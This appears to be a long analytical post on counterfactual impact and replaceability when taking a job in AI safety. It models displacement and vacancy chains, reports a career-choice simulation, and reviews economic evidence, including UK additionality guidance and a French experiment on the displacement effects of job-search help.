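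80,000 Hours had a similar experience when hiring a researcher. Several candidates decided against joining because they thought they were replaceable. The organization eventually hired Rob Wiblin, who it thought was probably better than the people it would have hired otherwise, so judged by that comparison alone, the candidates were right to stay away. But Wiblin had been executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague named Seb began spending half his time on that job, which left him less time for the Global Priorities Project, and the project then had to look for its own executive director. 80,000 Hours concluded that hiring someone else would have avoided two disruptive transitions, but it didn't estimate whether Wiblin's extra ability made up for them.

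### A simulation of career choices

A shortcut can give the wrong number and still lead to the right choice. One effective altruist tested how often this happens by simulating career choices and comparing four views of impact:

- On the naive view, a person's impact is their direct impact.
- On the single comparison view, it is their direct impact minus the runner-up's.
- On the replacement view, it is what they produce minus what a "replacement-level" person would have produced in the same job, meaning someone only just good enough to get into the field.
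- On the "God view", it is the net effect, which the simulation uses as the benchmark.

The replacement view comes from baseball, where a statistic called Wins Above Replacement compares a player with the substitute the team would otherwise have called up. To see why the substitute matters, suppose a hockey team can sign either a star left winger or an equally good right winger. Its best left winger is already close to star level, and its best right winger is mediocre by that standard. Signing the left winger may still help more if the team's worst left winger is a liability and its worst right winger is quite good, because everyone on the left moves down a place and the liability leaves the team.

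Mei is the replacement-level person in Ruth's example. She would have produced seven results at the nonprofit, so the replacement view gives Ruth an impact of 3. That estimate is too high because it counts every gap in ability as if it were in the best job. If all three jobs were worth 10, the estimate would be exact. The gains would be 1 + 1 + 1, which equals 10 × (1.0 − 0.7) because Daniel's and Farah's abilities cancel out.

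In each run, the simulation creates two fields of work, each with its own people and jobs. People's talent and the value of jobs are drawn from lognormal distributions, in which most values are modest and a few are very high. A person's output is their talent multiplied by the value of their job. The most talented people get the most valuable jobs, and anyone without a job produces nothing. The simulation then picks one employed person at random from each field and treats the two as one person who could work in either field, with the corresponding level of talent in each. It determines which field that person would choose under each view of impact. The simulation repeats this 10,000 times for each of four scenarios.

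| Field A | Field B | Naive | Single comparison | Replacement | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 49.9% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 1,000 more talented people, 100 jobs | 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 69.6% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 100 people, 10 jobs | 50.7% | 26.0% | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 people, 100 jobs | 200 people, 100 jobs | 67.9% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.5% |

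The percentages are the share of runs in which each view selected field A. The single comparison was close to the benchmark in three of the four scenarios, but not where one field was ten times as large as the other. There it selected the larger field in 26% of runs, compared with 49% for the benchmark.

People in a larger field are closer together in ability. Both fields hire the top tenth of their candidates, so the gap between the best and worst employees is about the same in each. A field with 100 jobs fits ten times as many people into that range as a field with 10, so the next-best person is about a tenth as far away. The single comparison includes only that small gap, but the displacement chain in the larger field also passes through about ten times as many jobs.

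In a simplified case, each job produces 10 times the ability of the person who holds it, and ability falls in equal steps from 1.0 for the best person to 0.7 for the first person without a job. In a small field with three jobs, the steps are 0.1, so the best person is worth 1 when compared only with the next best. In a large field with thirty jobs, the steps are 0.01, and the same comparison gives 0.1. Her net effect across all the jobs is 3 in both fields, made up of three gains of 1 in the small field and thirty gains of 0.1 in the large one.

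Someone who takes the naive view makes a different mistake, choosing the more talented field too often because they ignore how talented the other candidates there are. The author wasn't sure why the naive view also fails in the last scenario, but the cause is probably the same. Field A has ten candidates for each job and field B has two, so both the people hired in field A and those who would replace them are better.

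These percentages show how often each view chose field A, not how often it agreed with the benchmark in the same run. In the third scenario, a coin toss would choose field A about 50% of the time and appear to match the benchmark almost perfectly. The gap between 26.0% and 49.4% does prove that the single comparison chose wrongly in at least 23% of runs, but the replacement view's 53.4% could include many errors that cancel out.

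The author was cautious about the results too. The code might have bugs, and talent might not follow a lognormal distribution. The replacement view has no general proof, and it uses a statistic meant for comparing players to compare actions. Who counts as part of the field is also unclear. Ruth's replacement-level person might be someone barely able to test AI models, or barely able to work in AI safety at all. The author put only a 20% chance on the naive and single comparison views leading people to make substantially and avoidably wrong career decisions at least 10% of the time, and a 15% chance on people doing noticeably more good by using the replacement view. Other considerations, such as how important a problem is, might matter so much more that replaceability is hardly worth the effort.

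A larger problem for AI safety is that the benchmark fixes the number of jobs and assigns zero value to anyone without one. It therefore leaves out added positions, which made the biggest difference in Ruth's case. It also weights all good work in a field equally, even if Ruth and the people she displaces disagree about what is important.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The worked example and the simulation both assume that employers pick the better candidate. Suppose instead that the nonprofit mistakenly hires Ruth, whose true ability is 0.9, over Daniel, whose true ability is 1.0. Comparing only the two of them gives a loss of 1. But Daniel then produces six results at the institute, where Farah would have produced 4.8, and Farah produces 0.3 more at the think tank than Mei would have, so the full chain gives a gain of 0.5. A hiring mistake does less damage when the better candidate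 stays in the field, but if Daniel is discouraged and leaves, the whole loss of 1 remains.

Employers are more likely to make this mistake when candidates are close in ability. If twenty applicants are about equally good, the one with the highest score may simply have had a good interview. The gap between Ruth's score and Daniel's will then tend to exaggerate the difference in their work.

Timing can also change the figures. If Ruth had turned the nonprofit down, it might have needed two extra months to get Daniel started. He would then have produced 7.5 results in the first year instead of nine, and Ruth's advantage in that job would be 2.5 instead of 1. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* lists filling a job that might otherwise have been vacant for a couple of months as one way its writer's career has made a difference.

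Daniel may have to wait as well. *Counting steps for re-stabilization in a labor matching market* (2024) models a worker who resigns to get a better job, and the length of the vacancy chain she starts can represent how long she has to wait for it. If Daniel hears from the nonprofit after the institute has hired Farah, he can't displace her, and he may take the think tank job that Mei would have gotten. The net effect falls only from 1.9 to 1.6, so missing one opening makes little difference as long as he finds another. A long search matters more if he runs out of money and leaves AI safety.

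Evidence from chief executives suggests that employers often can't get a similar replacement quickly. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes what happened to companies after a chief executive died. The companies whose share prices reacted worst tended to become less profitable, and unusually many of them failed, while those with the most favorable reactions tended to do better afterwards. A death would have had little effect if companies could easily hire capable successors. Losing a research engineer will usually have a smaller effect, since a company has only one chief executive, but the results are a reason to doubt that a runner-up would always have produced nine tenths as much.

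They seem to conflict with earlier work on how much executives' ability is worth. *The Difference That CEOs Make* (Terviö 2008) models a market in which both talented executives and top positions are scarce, and uses pay and company values to infer differences in ability. Differences between companies explained most of the variation in pay. The inferred differences in ability were small and mattered relatively little to shareholders. Similarly, Ruth might be worth a great deal in a valuable AI safety job even though she is only slightly better than Daniel.

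Both findings could be true if executives differ more in how well they suit a particular company than in general ability. The study of deaths measured how well executives matched their companies, which a single scale of ability can't represent. Multiplying ability by job value assumes such a scale. If Daniel is nine tenths as good as Ruth at the nonprofit, he must also be nine tenths as good at the university, where he would produce 5.4 results. Under this rule, putting the better person in the more valuable job always increases the total.

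In the first example where Daniel replaced Ruth at the university, he produced only four results, and her move caused a loss of one. Ruth is better than Daniel at both jobs, by one result at the nonprofit and by two at the university. Her comparative advantage, the job in which she is best relative to other people, is therefore at the university, although she produces more at the nonprofit. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends thinking about the best allocation of job seekers across all the open roles and moving toward it. This handles cases like Daniel's better than a ranking does, though it requires guessing how each person would do in several jobs.

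The multiplication could also be wrong in the other direction. If a better researcher adds the same amount wherever she works, the total effect depends only on who ends up without a job, not on who gets which one.

Finally, the sum counts each person's results separately, but colleagues affect one another's work. A comment on *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a hypothetical lawyer who saves other staff four full-time years of paperwork and legal research annually. Suppose Ruth writes a tool that makes five colleagues 5% more productive, and each of them normally produces eight results a year. The tool adds two results a year, twice her advantage over Daniel in her own work. Those results count toward her net effect only if Daniel wouldn't have written something similar.

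New employees can also take up colleagues' time. Daniel has just finished a fellowship, while Farah may have years of experience. Suppose a senior researcher produces eight results a year, and supervising Daniel takes an extra tenth of that researcher's time. The institute then loses 0.8 results and gains only 0.6 from Daniel's greater ability, so it would have done better with Farah.

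## Does the chain end with someone leaving the field or with an extra job filled?

When candidates are about equally able, the moves in the middle of a displacement chain nearly cancel out, so the net effect of a hire depends mostly on what the last displaced person does. If they fill an extra job, AI safety has one more worker than it would have had. If they leave to work outside AI safety, the field stays the same size.

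### A model of how chains end

Suppose again that Ruth comes from outside the field and takes the nonprofit's job. Let u be the probability that the job would have stayed empty without her. In that case she displaces no one, and the field gains a worker. Otherwise she displaces Daniel, and one of three things happens to him:

- With probability s, he takes a job that someone else would have had, and that person then faces the same three possibilities.
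- With probability c, he takes an added position, and the field gains a worker.
- With probability e, he exits, and the field gains nobody.

These three probabilities add up to 1. Let P be the chance that a chain ends in an added position once Ruth has displaced Daniel. Either Daniel finds one himself, with probability c, or he displaces someone else, with probability s, and that person has the same chance P:

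P = c + sP

Since 1 − s equals c + e, this gives P = c/(c + e). Including the case where Ruth displaces no one, the expected net gain in people is:

G = u + (1 − u) × c/(c + e)

With invented values of u = 0.2, s = 0.5, c = 0.2 and e = 0.3, P is 0.4 and G is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. On average, about two such hires add one person to the field. In 48% of cases, someone leaves the field because Ruth arrived.

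The formula for G doesn't contain s, which affects only the chain's length. Once a chain starts, it displaces 1/(1 − s) people on average, by the same arithmetic as in White's vacancy chains.

| Displaces someone else (s) | Takes an added position (c) | Exits (e) | Average number of people displaced once a chain starts | Net gain in people (u = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.52 |
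| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.80 |

In a longer chain, more people have a chance to find an added position, but more people may also leave the field. The first three rows have the same ratio of c to e, so they have the same gain. The gain differs only in the last row, where displaced people find added positions three times as often as they leave the field.

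This requires everyone in the chain to have the same chances. Suppose instead that Daniel is three times as likely to find an added position as to exit. The less experienced people after him are four times as likely to exit as to find an added position, and half of them displace someone else. If Daniel has a 20% chance of displacing someone, the net gain is 0.71. If he has a 60% chance, it falls to 0.54, because the outcome more often depends on people who are likely to leave.

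The values also have to be consistent with one another. In the main example, a displaced person who stays in AI safety gets an added position 29% of the time (two times in seven), but Ruth's own job had only a 20% chance of being one that would have stayed empty. Both figures can be right if some displaced people create their own positions, for example by winning a grant for a new project. If displaced people only apply for jobs like Ruth's, c should be about 0.14 and s about 0.56, and the gain is 0.45.

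The gain also depends on u. 80,000 Hours warned in 2015 that employers often can't find a substitute, but it gave no figures. If u were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the gain in the main example would be 0.76.

### One more worker in a textbook labor market

The textbook model's gain of between zero and one job also depends on a ratio. Suppose that for every cent the wage falls, employers hire two more people and three workers leave for other industries. When one extra person joins the market, the wage has to fall by a fifth of a cent to make room. Employers then hire 0.4 more people on average, and 0.6 of a worker leaves. The general formula is:

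extra jobs = demand elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the wage changes by 1%, ignoring the minus sign. When the wage falls, demand elasticity describes how many more people employers hire, and supply elasticity describes how many workers leave.

The fraction has the same form as c/(c + e), with new hiring in place of added positions and departures in place of exits. This is only an analogy, and neither 80,000 Hours nor the critics of replaceability draw it. In the textbook model, a lower wage causes both the new hiring and the departures, whereas in AI safety Daniel may exit because he has run out of savings, even if wages haven't changed.

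Ben Kuhn used the same fraction in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, but described it as the share of the gains that goes to applicants rather than firms. This differs from the number of extra jobs, though both approach one when employers respond strongly. Kuhn treated threshold hiring as the extreme case, in which demand is infinitely elastic. He concluded that replaceability usually fails or is impossible to assess. Todd replied that one more willing worker typically creates 0.2 to 0.8 jobs.

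80,000 Hours' 2014 estimates of extra jobs by industry depended mostly on which of these two responses it judged to be stronger. Its estimate for charities, between one half and one, relies on people's commitment to the work, and it is doubtful that the estimate applies to AI safety nonprofits. In the same post, 80,000 Hours suggests that demand is probably inelastic wherever people's knowledge is the main input, because employers can't easily substitute equipment for researchers or the reverse. That would reduce the number of extra jobs. Commitment alone doesn't create jobs either, because if Daniel and everyone after him keep applying for years but no employer adds a position, someone still lacks a job. The textbook model avoids this only because wages in it fall until employers hire more.

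When wages can't fall, an extra willing worker doesn't add a job. This is the case in the Asian garment industry, where many employers pay a binding minimum wage, and a government institute with fixed pay grades and a fixed headcount would be similar. The result can also depend on seniority. In the UK, an extra applicant to medical school adds no doctors because the number of places is fixed, but a qualified doctor who stays in the profession adds about half a doctor (Gregory Lewis estimates 0.6). By the same logic, taking one of thirty places in an AI safety fellowship may add nobody to the field, while joining later as an experienced researcher may add someone.

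Measurements can't narrow the range much. To measure demand, an economist needs an event that changes how many people want to work in an industry but leaves everything else about it alone, and such events are rare. Even estimates for the same occupation disagree. Sullivan (1989) put the elasticity of nurses' supply to an individual hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, while Staiger and colleagues (2010) put it at about 0.1. If demand elasticity were 1, an extra nurse would create 0.21 jobs with the highest of these figures and 0.91 with the lowest. (An individual hospital isn't a whole labor market, so the calculation only illustrates how much the answer depends on the estimate.)

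### Christiano's case against following the chain

In 2013 Paul Christiano, who later became known for his AI safety research, argued that there is no point in following a long chain. If he takes one job, the person he displaces takes another, and so on, with each move slightly affecting wages, and nobody can predict the combined result. He suggested comparing the whole labor market with and without him. If the market uses people roughly efficiently in both cases, employers fill the most valuable jobs either way, and his arrival adds only the best work that nobody was yet doing. His impact is therefore the same whichever job he takes.

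Suppose everyone is equally able. The jobs at the nonprofit, the institute and the think tank are worth 10, 6 and 3, and the best work that nobody is doing yet is worth 2. If Ruth takes any of the three jobs, each person displaced takes the next best one, until someone does the work worth 2. Her net effect is therefore 2, even if she takes the nonprofit job.

Christiano then qualified this. Philanthropists and governments pay for work that markets don't reward, so the newcomer adds the work that is most rewarded, whatever the source of the reward. People also have different skills, so a researcher who joins adds the most rewarded research. If she has two skills, her choice between them has an effect only if nobody else with both is undecided, since an undecided person may switch and offset it. Someone who chooses a job to do good also slightly changes what the workforce as a whole is willing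 to do. The argument fails for someone who takes jobs that nobody else would consider. Christiano wasn't sure that his later steps were reasonable. In the comments on *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Todd called the analysis the best attempt he knew.

The chain model supports part of this argument. Its formula depends on u, c and e but not on the value of Ruth's job. If those three are the same for every job, her choice doesn't affect the size of the field. But u may differ between jobs. Suppose a university has a research post worth 8 that it can't fill because its pay scale is too low for the few people who could do the work. If Ruth doesn't mind the pay, she would add 8 there but only 2 at the nonprofit. An efficient market would have filled the university's post before the think tank's job, which is worth 3.

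We can expect such gaps in AI safety for several reasons. On an 80,000 Hours podcast in 2020, Todd pointed out that universities pay researchers on fixed scales even though some contribute far more than others, and that funders can't quickly buy people who care deeply about a problem. A field can therefore have money for jobs but nobody suited to them, especially when time is short. In its advice on coordination, 80,000 Hours says that extra people would probably still be more useful in some of the effective altruism community's main areas than in others, and that many worthwhile job swaps never happen.

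Kuhn objected more broadly that hiring decisions are opaque because applicants lack salary data and firms can't judge applicants well. Christiano replied that opacity is no reason to assume that one more applicant means one more worker. Without knowing the particular case well, he would still use the simple economic estimate. That seems right as a default. But if the university has advertised its post three times without finding anyone, Ruth knows enough about her case to set the default aside.

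Even an efficient market fills only the jobs that funders and employers reward most. If funders undervalue some kind of safety research, the last person in the chain won't do it.

### When there are no good jobs left

In the 2020 podcast, Todd and Arden Koehler, a researcher at 80,000 Hours, discussed what happens to the person who misses out on a job. Todd repeated his 2015 point that this person can do other good work if they care about the same problems. He added that this balances the usual worry about replaceability. The hire frees a whole person for other work if someone else would certainly have taken the job, and is responsible for everything the job achieves if nobody would have. This matches the chain model when nobody exits (e = 0), where the net gain is 1 whatever u is.

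Koehler posed the case of a world with only a hundred opportunities to do great work. Taking the hundredth doesn't free the displaced person to do great work elsewhere, because no opportunities are left. She thought this was a real concern while organizations lacked the capacity to take on more people. In this case, the model's c is zero and the net gain is u, the chance that the job would otherwise have stayed empty.

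Todd agreed that this could happen but said there was a lower bound, because almost anyone can earn to give. By this he meant taking a job that pays more than the alternative and donating more as a result. Koehler added that the job could be moderately paid and the donation 10% of income. If d is the good that an exiting person's extra donations do, as a fraction of the good they would do in an AI safety job, the formula becomes:

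G = u + (1 − u) × (c + e × d)/(c + e)

With d = 0.1, the value in the main example rises from 0.52 to about 0.57. In Koehler's imagined world, where u and c are zero, the total gain is 0.1. Todd conceded that if donating does much less good than the job, the person hired is again more replaceable.

His lower bound describes what a displaced person could do, but he said later in the conversation that the other good thing counts only if the person actually does it. If Daniel takes an ordinary software job after a year of rejections, he may not donate at all. If he does donate, only the amount beyond what he would have given while working at the nonprofit counts. If he would have earned $100,000 at the nonprofit and earns $150,000 at a software company, and would give away 10% in either job, his exit adds $5,000 a year in donations, not $15,000.

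Todd also made two claims about the state of the field in 2020 that move the estimate in different directions. He said that anyone good enough at technical AI safety research could usually get a job, because plenty of groups had money to hire, but that the wider community was short of managers and of organizations that could train people. The two claims could have been true of different people. For an experienced researcher, u would have been high, because few others could do the work. For someone with less experience, c would have been low, because few employers could take on an extra beginner. A single set of values for the whole field would describe neither group well.

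He guessed that supply and demand alone reduce a person's apparent impact by about half on average, a figure Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". He thought people should spend more effort on estimating how much good an organization does, since they are often wrong about that by much more than a factor of two. But a factor of two can still change which of two similar jobs is better, and in this model G could be anywhere from zero to one.

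### Loops

So far we have assumed that Ruth comes from outside the field. If she already works at the university, her move to the nonprofit fills one job in the field and vacates another. When u, c and e are the same for both jobs, the expected change in the field's size is zero. But suppose that without her, the university job would have a 60% chance of staying empty and the nonprofit job a 20% chance. With c and e as before, she adds an average of 0.76 people to the field by working at the university and 0.52 by working at the nonprofit, so her move shrinks the field by an average of 0.24 people.

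The university may also hire Daniel, which closes the chain into a loop. Ruth and Daniel then hold the same two jobs between them as they would have if she had stayed, only the other way round. Nobody exits and nobody fills an added position. The net effect depends entirely on who suits which job:

net effect = (Ruth − Daniel) at the nonprofit − (Ruth − Daniel) at the university

With the figures from the original example, this is 1 − 2 = −1. A longer loop works similarly. If Daniel goes to the institute and Farah, whom he displaces, goes to the university, three people still hold three jobs, and only the fit between people and jobs changes.

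80,000 Hours gives an example of a swap that does more good. One person is good at software engineering and average at operations, the work of keeping an organization running. Another could do the same operations job, or could work in finance and donate more than the engineer could. It is best for the engineer to take the operations job, despite being less suited to it, so that the other person can go into finance. This works only if the other person then goes into finance, and the article expects real communities to respond this way only partly.

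It also matters whether anyone outside the loop could do the jobs. An EA Forum post, *comparative advantage in the talent market*, considers two activists, the more experienced of whom is also a biologist. In its example, the biologist should research meat replacements and leave advocacy to the other. But if the world had more than enough people who could do that research and too few activists, both should go into advocacy. Similarly, if a dozen other people could do Ruth's university job well, there is less reason for her or Daniel to stay there.

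### When the next few years matter most

A chain takes time to produce an extra worker. While Daniel is looking for a job, the field has gained Ruth and lost him, so its size hasn't changed. If he then displaces Farah, she has to start looking, and the field still has no extra worker. The field gains one only when someone at the end of the chain starts work in an added position.

If only the next two and a half years matter and each search takes six months, the first search uses up a fifth of the time. As an approximation, each search reduces the value of whatever comes after it by a fifth. The chance P then becomes a discounted value, 0.8c/(1 − 0.8s), and the length of the chain now matters. In the first three rows of the table, which all had a gain of 0.52, the gain falls to 0.46 when each chain displaces one person, 0.41 when the average is two, and 0.34 when it is five. The part that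 comes from u doesn't change, because a job that would have stayed empty has someone in it as soon as Ruth starts.

A hire can also be more valuable if displacement is delayed. In the podcast, Todd described a startup with 50 employees that could eventually employ a thousand. It hires everyone who is good enough, as fast as its managers can cope. A new employee displaces no one until the startup reaches its full size, which may take many years, and people often leave a job within that time anyway. Christiano may still be right that employers raise their standards as a field gets crowded, but people would lose out later. If Ruth's arrival causes an employer to turn someone away only after three years, she has already added three years of work. The later loss offsets less of that gain when work in the early years matters more.

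How much weight to give the early years is uncertain. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects work on threats to humanity's survival to go on for decades, and the value of much of it depends on when people do it. A person who joins at the end of a slow chain might be too late to influence an early decision but in time for work that can only begin later. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that only the next two and a half years count, and a 50% chance that delay doesn't reduce the value of the work, the gain in the main example is about 0.47, halfway between 0.41 and 0.52.

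## What have economists measured when newcomers compete for jobs?

The probabilities in the chain model were invented. Governments have reason to want measured ones, because a ministry that pays for 500 jobs, or trains 500 people, needs to know how many more people will be in work as a result. Economists call this the program's additionality, the part of its visible result that would not have happened without it. British officials estimate it by subtracting a series of deductions from the visible result, often using rough percentages. In France, economists measured one of these deductions, displacement, with an experiment in 235 local labor markets.

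### The parts of an additionality estimate

The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), written for people who appraise local housing and job schemes in England, has four deductions and one addition:

- Deadweight is what would have happened anyway.
- Leakage is the benefit that goes to people outside the target area or group.
- Displacement is what the target area loses elsewhere because of the scheme, for example when a supported firm takes customers or skilled staff from its neighbors.
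- Substitution is displacement inside a single firm, as when an employer takes on a jobless person to get a subsidy and another employee loses a job.
- The multiplier is the further activity that follows when firms buy from local suppliers and new employees spend their wages nearby.

Suppose a funder pays for the fellowship Daniel is finishing, and counts the fellows who go on to AI safety jobs. Fellows who would have found such jobs anyway are deadweight. Those who end up in ordinary software jobs are leakage. Displacement occurs if Daniel takes the institute job that Farah would have had. Substitution occurs if the nonprofit drops a junior employee because the funder will pay a fellow's salary. If Daniel writes a tool that speeds up his colleagues' work, that is a kind of multiplier.

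In one of the Agency's examples, a business support scheme is expected to create 500 jobs in a neighborhood where the same firms would have created 80 without help. A tenth of the jobs go to people from elsewhere, half of the remainder displace other local jobs, and local spending adds 15%:

with the scheme: 500 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.15 ≈ 259

without the scheme: 80 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.15 ≈ 41

net additional jobs: 259 − 41 = 218

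(This example has no substitution, which would add one more factor to each line.) The same deductions apply to both lines because the 80 jobs would also have displaced others, so subtracting all 80 from 259 would deduct too much.

Fewer than half of the 500 jobs are additional. Most of the reduction comes from displacement, and the 50% used for displacement is only the Homes and Communities Agency's default for a "medium" level. The Agency preferred surveys or evidence from similar schemes, and considered a default inadequate if the official had not thought about whether it fitted the case. The Agency has since become Homes England, and its guide is no longer current. But MHCLG, the ministry responsible for housing and local government in England, still estimates additionality by multiplying the share left after deadweight by the share left after displacement.

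The answer also depends on how far away the evaluator looks. City Challenge was a British program to regenerate run-down urban areas. Its final evaluation, which the Agency cites, estimated how many of the jobs that people got through its training projects came at the expense of others:

| Area considered | Displacement of jobs gained through training |
|---|---|
| City Challenge area | 8% |
| Local authority district | 31% |
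| County | 77% |
| United Kingdom | 80% |

Within the target area alone, 92% of these jobs would have appeared additional, apart from any deadweight, but the figure for the whole country was 20%. The length of a vacancy chain also depends on where its boundary is drawn. An AI safety fellowship that asks only its own alumni and their employers about displacement could easily miss the people who lost out at other organizations.

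Growth also makes deadweight easy to underestimate. In the Agency's example, employment in an area rises from 8,000 to 20,000 over ten years, but would have reached 15,000 without any intervention. The intervention therefore added only 5,000 of the 12,000 new jobs. If AI safety would have grown anyway, a program that has doubled its placements can't take credit for the whole increase.

### When every new job empties an old one

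HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's current rules for appraising public spending, starts from a harsher assumption. Under its "principle of full displacement of jobs", officials should generally assume that whoever fills a new job has left another one elsewhere in the economy. To claim that a proposal will raise the total supply of labor, an official needs compelling evidence and the agreement of the organization's chief economist.

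A new job can still have value under this principle. HM Treasury lists moving workers from less productive to more productive jobs as one way a proposal can raise productivity. If a software engineer leaves a bank for Ruth's old job at the university, AI safety gains a worker even though the total number of workers in Britain stays the same. The country gains the difference between the value of the engineer's work at the university and at the bank, plus or minus the effect of whatever happens at the bank after she leaves.

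This assumption is too strict as a rule for AI safety alone, since the field can grow by drawing people from the rest of the economy. It is about right for a new post that only people already in the field could fill. The Agency's guide also notes that a job that goes to someone outside the target group may start a vacancy chain that ends with a member of the group, a benefit that a simple count of leakage would miss.

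### How a trial can mistake displacement for success

Researchers usually test whether a program helps people get jobs by offering it to some of them at random and comparing them with the rest. This method can fail when both groups apply for the same jobs, because people in the program may take jobs that the others would have gotten.

Suppose 100 people are looking for work in a town with 40 vacancies, and each has a 40% chance of getting one. A program then helps 50 of them search one and a half times as effectively. The town now has the equivalent of 125 searchers (50 × 1.5 + 50), and people get jobs in proportion to how effectively they search. How much each person's chances change depends on whether employers respond by creating more jobs.

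| | No program | Jobs stay at 40 | Jobs rise to 45 | Jobs rise to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for people who get help | – | 48% | 54% | 60% |
| Chance for everyone else | 40% | 32% | 36% | 40% |
| Gap between the two groups | – | 16 points | 18 points | 20 points |
| Extra people in work | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The gap between people who got help and those who didn't is nearly as large when the program creates no jobs as when it creates ten. In the second column, the people who got help gained eight percentage points, and the others lost eight. A trial that compares only these two groups adds the loss to the gain, so the program appears to help by 16 points. The losses show up only in a comparison with a similar town that has no program, where the chance is still 40%.

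Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, use a more general version of this model. It centers on the tightness of the labor market, θ, which is the number of vacancies divided by total search effort:

θ = v / (e × u₁ + u₀)

Here v is the number of vacancies, u₁ the number of job seekers who get help, u₀ the number who don't, and e the effectiveness of a helped person's search, which was 1.5 in the example. An unhelped person's chance of finding a job rises and falls with θ. In the standard theory, vacancies increase in proportion to search effort, so θ stays the same and nobody loses. But if employers also need something fixed in the short run, such as managers or equipment, each extra worker is worth less to them than the one before. Vacancies then rise proportionally less than search effort, θ falls, and unhelped people are less likely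 to find jobs.

In AI safety, managers' time and grant size could both be fixed inputs of this kind. The second column of the table corresponds to a field where displaced people never find an added position, and the last column to one where they always do.

### The French experiment

Crépon and colleagues tested this on a French program for people under 30 who had at least a two-year college degree and had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. The government paid private agencies to give each job seeker a personal caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week and look for suitable openings. An agency received 25% of its fee when someone enrolled, 40% when that person signed a contract for a job of more than six months, and the last 35% if they were still employed six months later. The maximum fee was between €1,600 and €2,100 per person.

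The researchers sorted the experiment's 235 areas into 47 groups of five, similar in size and population. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each area would get the offer. Most of the analysis covers 11,806 people who had not reported having a job at the start and who answered a survey eight months later.

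The areas where nobody was offered help serve as the comparison, like the town without a program. People in the other areas who weren't offered help had no more of it than people in the comparison areas, so any difference between the two groups, apart from chance, comes from competition with those who were offered help.

| Comparison after eight months | Fixed-term contract of at least six months | Any stable job |
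|---|---|---|
| People with an offer, compared with people without one in program areas | +2.3 points | +2.5 points |
| People without an offer in program areas, compared with untouched areas | −1.3 points | −2.1 points |
| People with an offer, compared with untouched areas | +1.0 point | +0.4 points |

The last row is the sum of the first two. An ordinary trial would have produced only the first row, which would have suggested that the program raised stable employment by 2.5 points. Compared with people in areas without the program, the people it was meant to help gained 0.4 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

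The estimates of harm are imprecise. The loss of 1.3 points could easily be chance, and the loss of 2.1 points passes only a lenient statistical test. Taken literally, the figures for stable jobs would also mean that the program reduced employment in areas where half of the eligible people got an offer, since that half gained 0.4 points and the other half lost 2.1. There is no obvious reason why job-hunting advice would destroy jobs, so part of the loss is probably noise. The evidence that the net gain was small is stronger than the evidence for any exact amount of displacement.

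Larger losses in areas where more people got help would have been a clearer sign of displacement. The researchers didn't find this pattern, but they were unlikely to detect it even if it existed. On average, eligible people made up only 19% of the young job seekers they might compete with, so raising the share of eligible people with an offer from 25% to 75% extended offers to only another 9.5% of those job seekers. Even among eligible people who had no job at the start, only 43% of those with an offer enrolled.

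The gains were also transitory, and the journal version of the study, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), concludes that the program had very little net benefit. The agencies earned most of their fee only if a client found a job within six months, so they had little reason to care whether someone else would have taken the same job. Where for-profit agencies ran the program, they placed more of their clients, and other job seekers lost correspondingly more. A funder that rewards AI safety fellowships for placements alone gives them a similar incentive.

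### What a count of jobs captures

The French survey recorded whether people had jobs but not who displaced whom, so it measures only where displacement chains end. If a graduate misses out on one job but finds another within eight months, displacing a second graduate who is still looking, the survey records him as employed and her as without a job.

Some displacement chains end with people the survey didn't cover. A displaced graduate may take a job from someone with less education, or from someone who has been unemployed for only two months, and neither was eligible for the program. The researchers had no usable data on such people, so they looked for indirect evidence by comparing occupations. A roofer with a college degree competes mostly with people who don't have one, while a young lawyer competes mostly with other graduates, so graduates should bear more of the losses in law than in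 roofing.

The results partly fit this prediction. In the quarter of occupations with the highest share of graduates, people without an offer lost about three times as much in fixed-term contracts as they did in the full sample. For stable jobs of all kinds, only men showed the expected pattern. Men also accounted for most of the displacement in the main results. The researchers had not expected a difference between the sexes and could not firmly explain it, which is another reason to be cautious about relying on any one of these figures.

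Applicants for junior AI safety research posts probably resemble the young lawyers more than the roofers, because many have similar training and apply to the same few employers. If so, a fellowship that improves its fellows' applications may help them get jobs that would otherwise have gone to people who narrowly missed a place on it. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would then count those jobs twice, as a fellow's gain and as a rejected applicant's loss.

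Other features of the experiment are harder to apply to AI safety hiring. The untouched areas worked as a comparison because French job seekers rarely moved. Only 17% of the eligible people who found a job in a given quarter had to relocate for it. An AI safety employer may recruit from several countries or let people work remotely, so a large fellowship could affect applicants everywhere, leaving no comparison group. The program also helped people who were already looking for work, whereas a fellowship may attract people who would never otherwise have considered AI safety, adding both competition and skill.

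A count of jobs also counts every hire equally. If Ruth does the nonprofit's job slightly better than Daniel would have, a survey like the French one would still show no effect from hiring her instead of him. It could show whether the field has more workers, but not whether the better candidate got the job.

### Weak markets and strong ones

In the French model, better job search should displace more people when employers are hiring less, because searching harder then mostly changes who gets the few vacancies. When employers are short of applicants, a better search is more likely to fill a job that would have stayed open.

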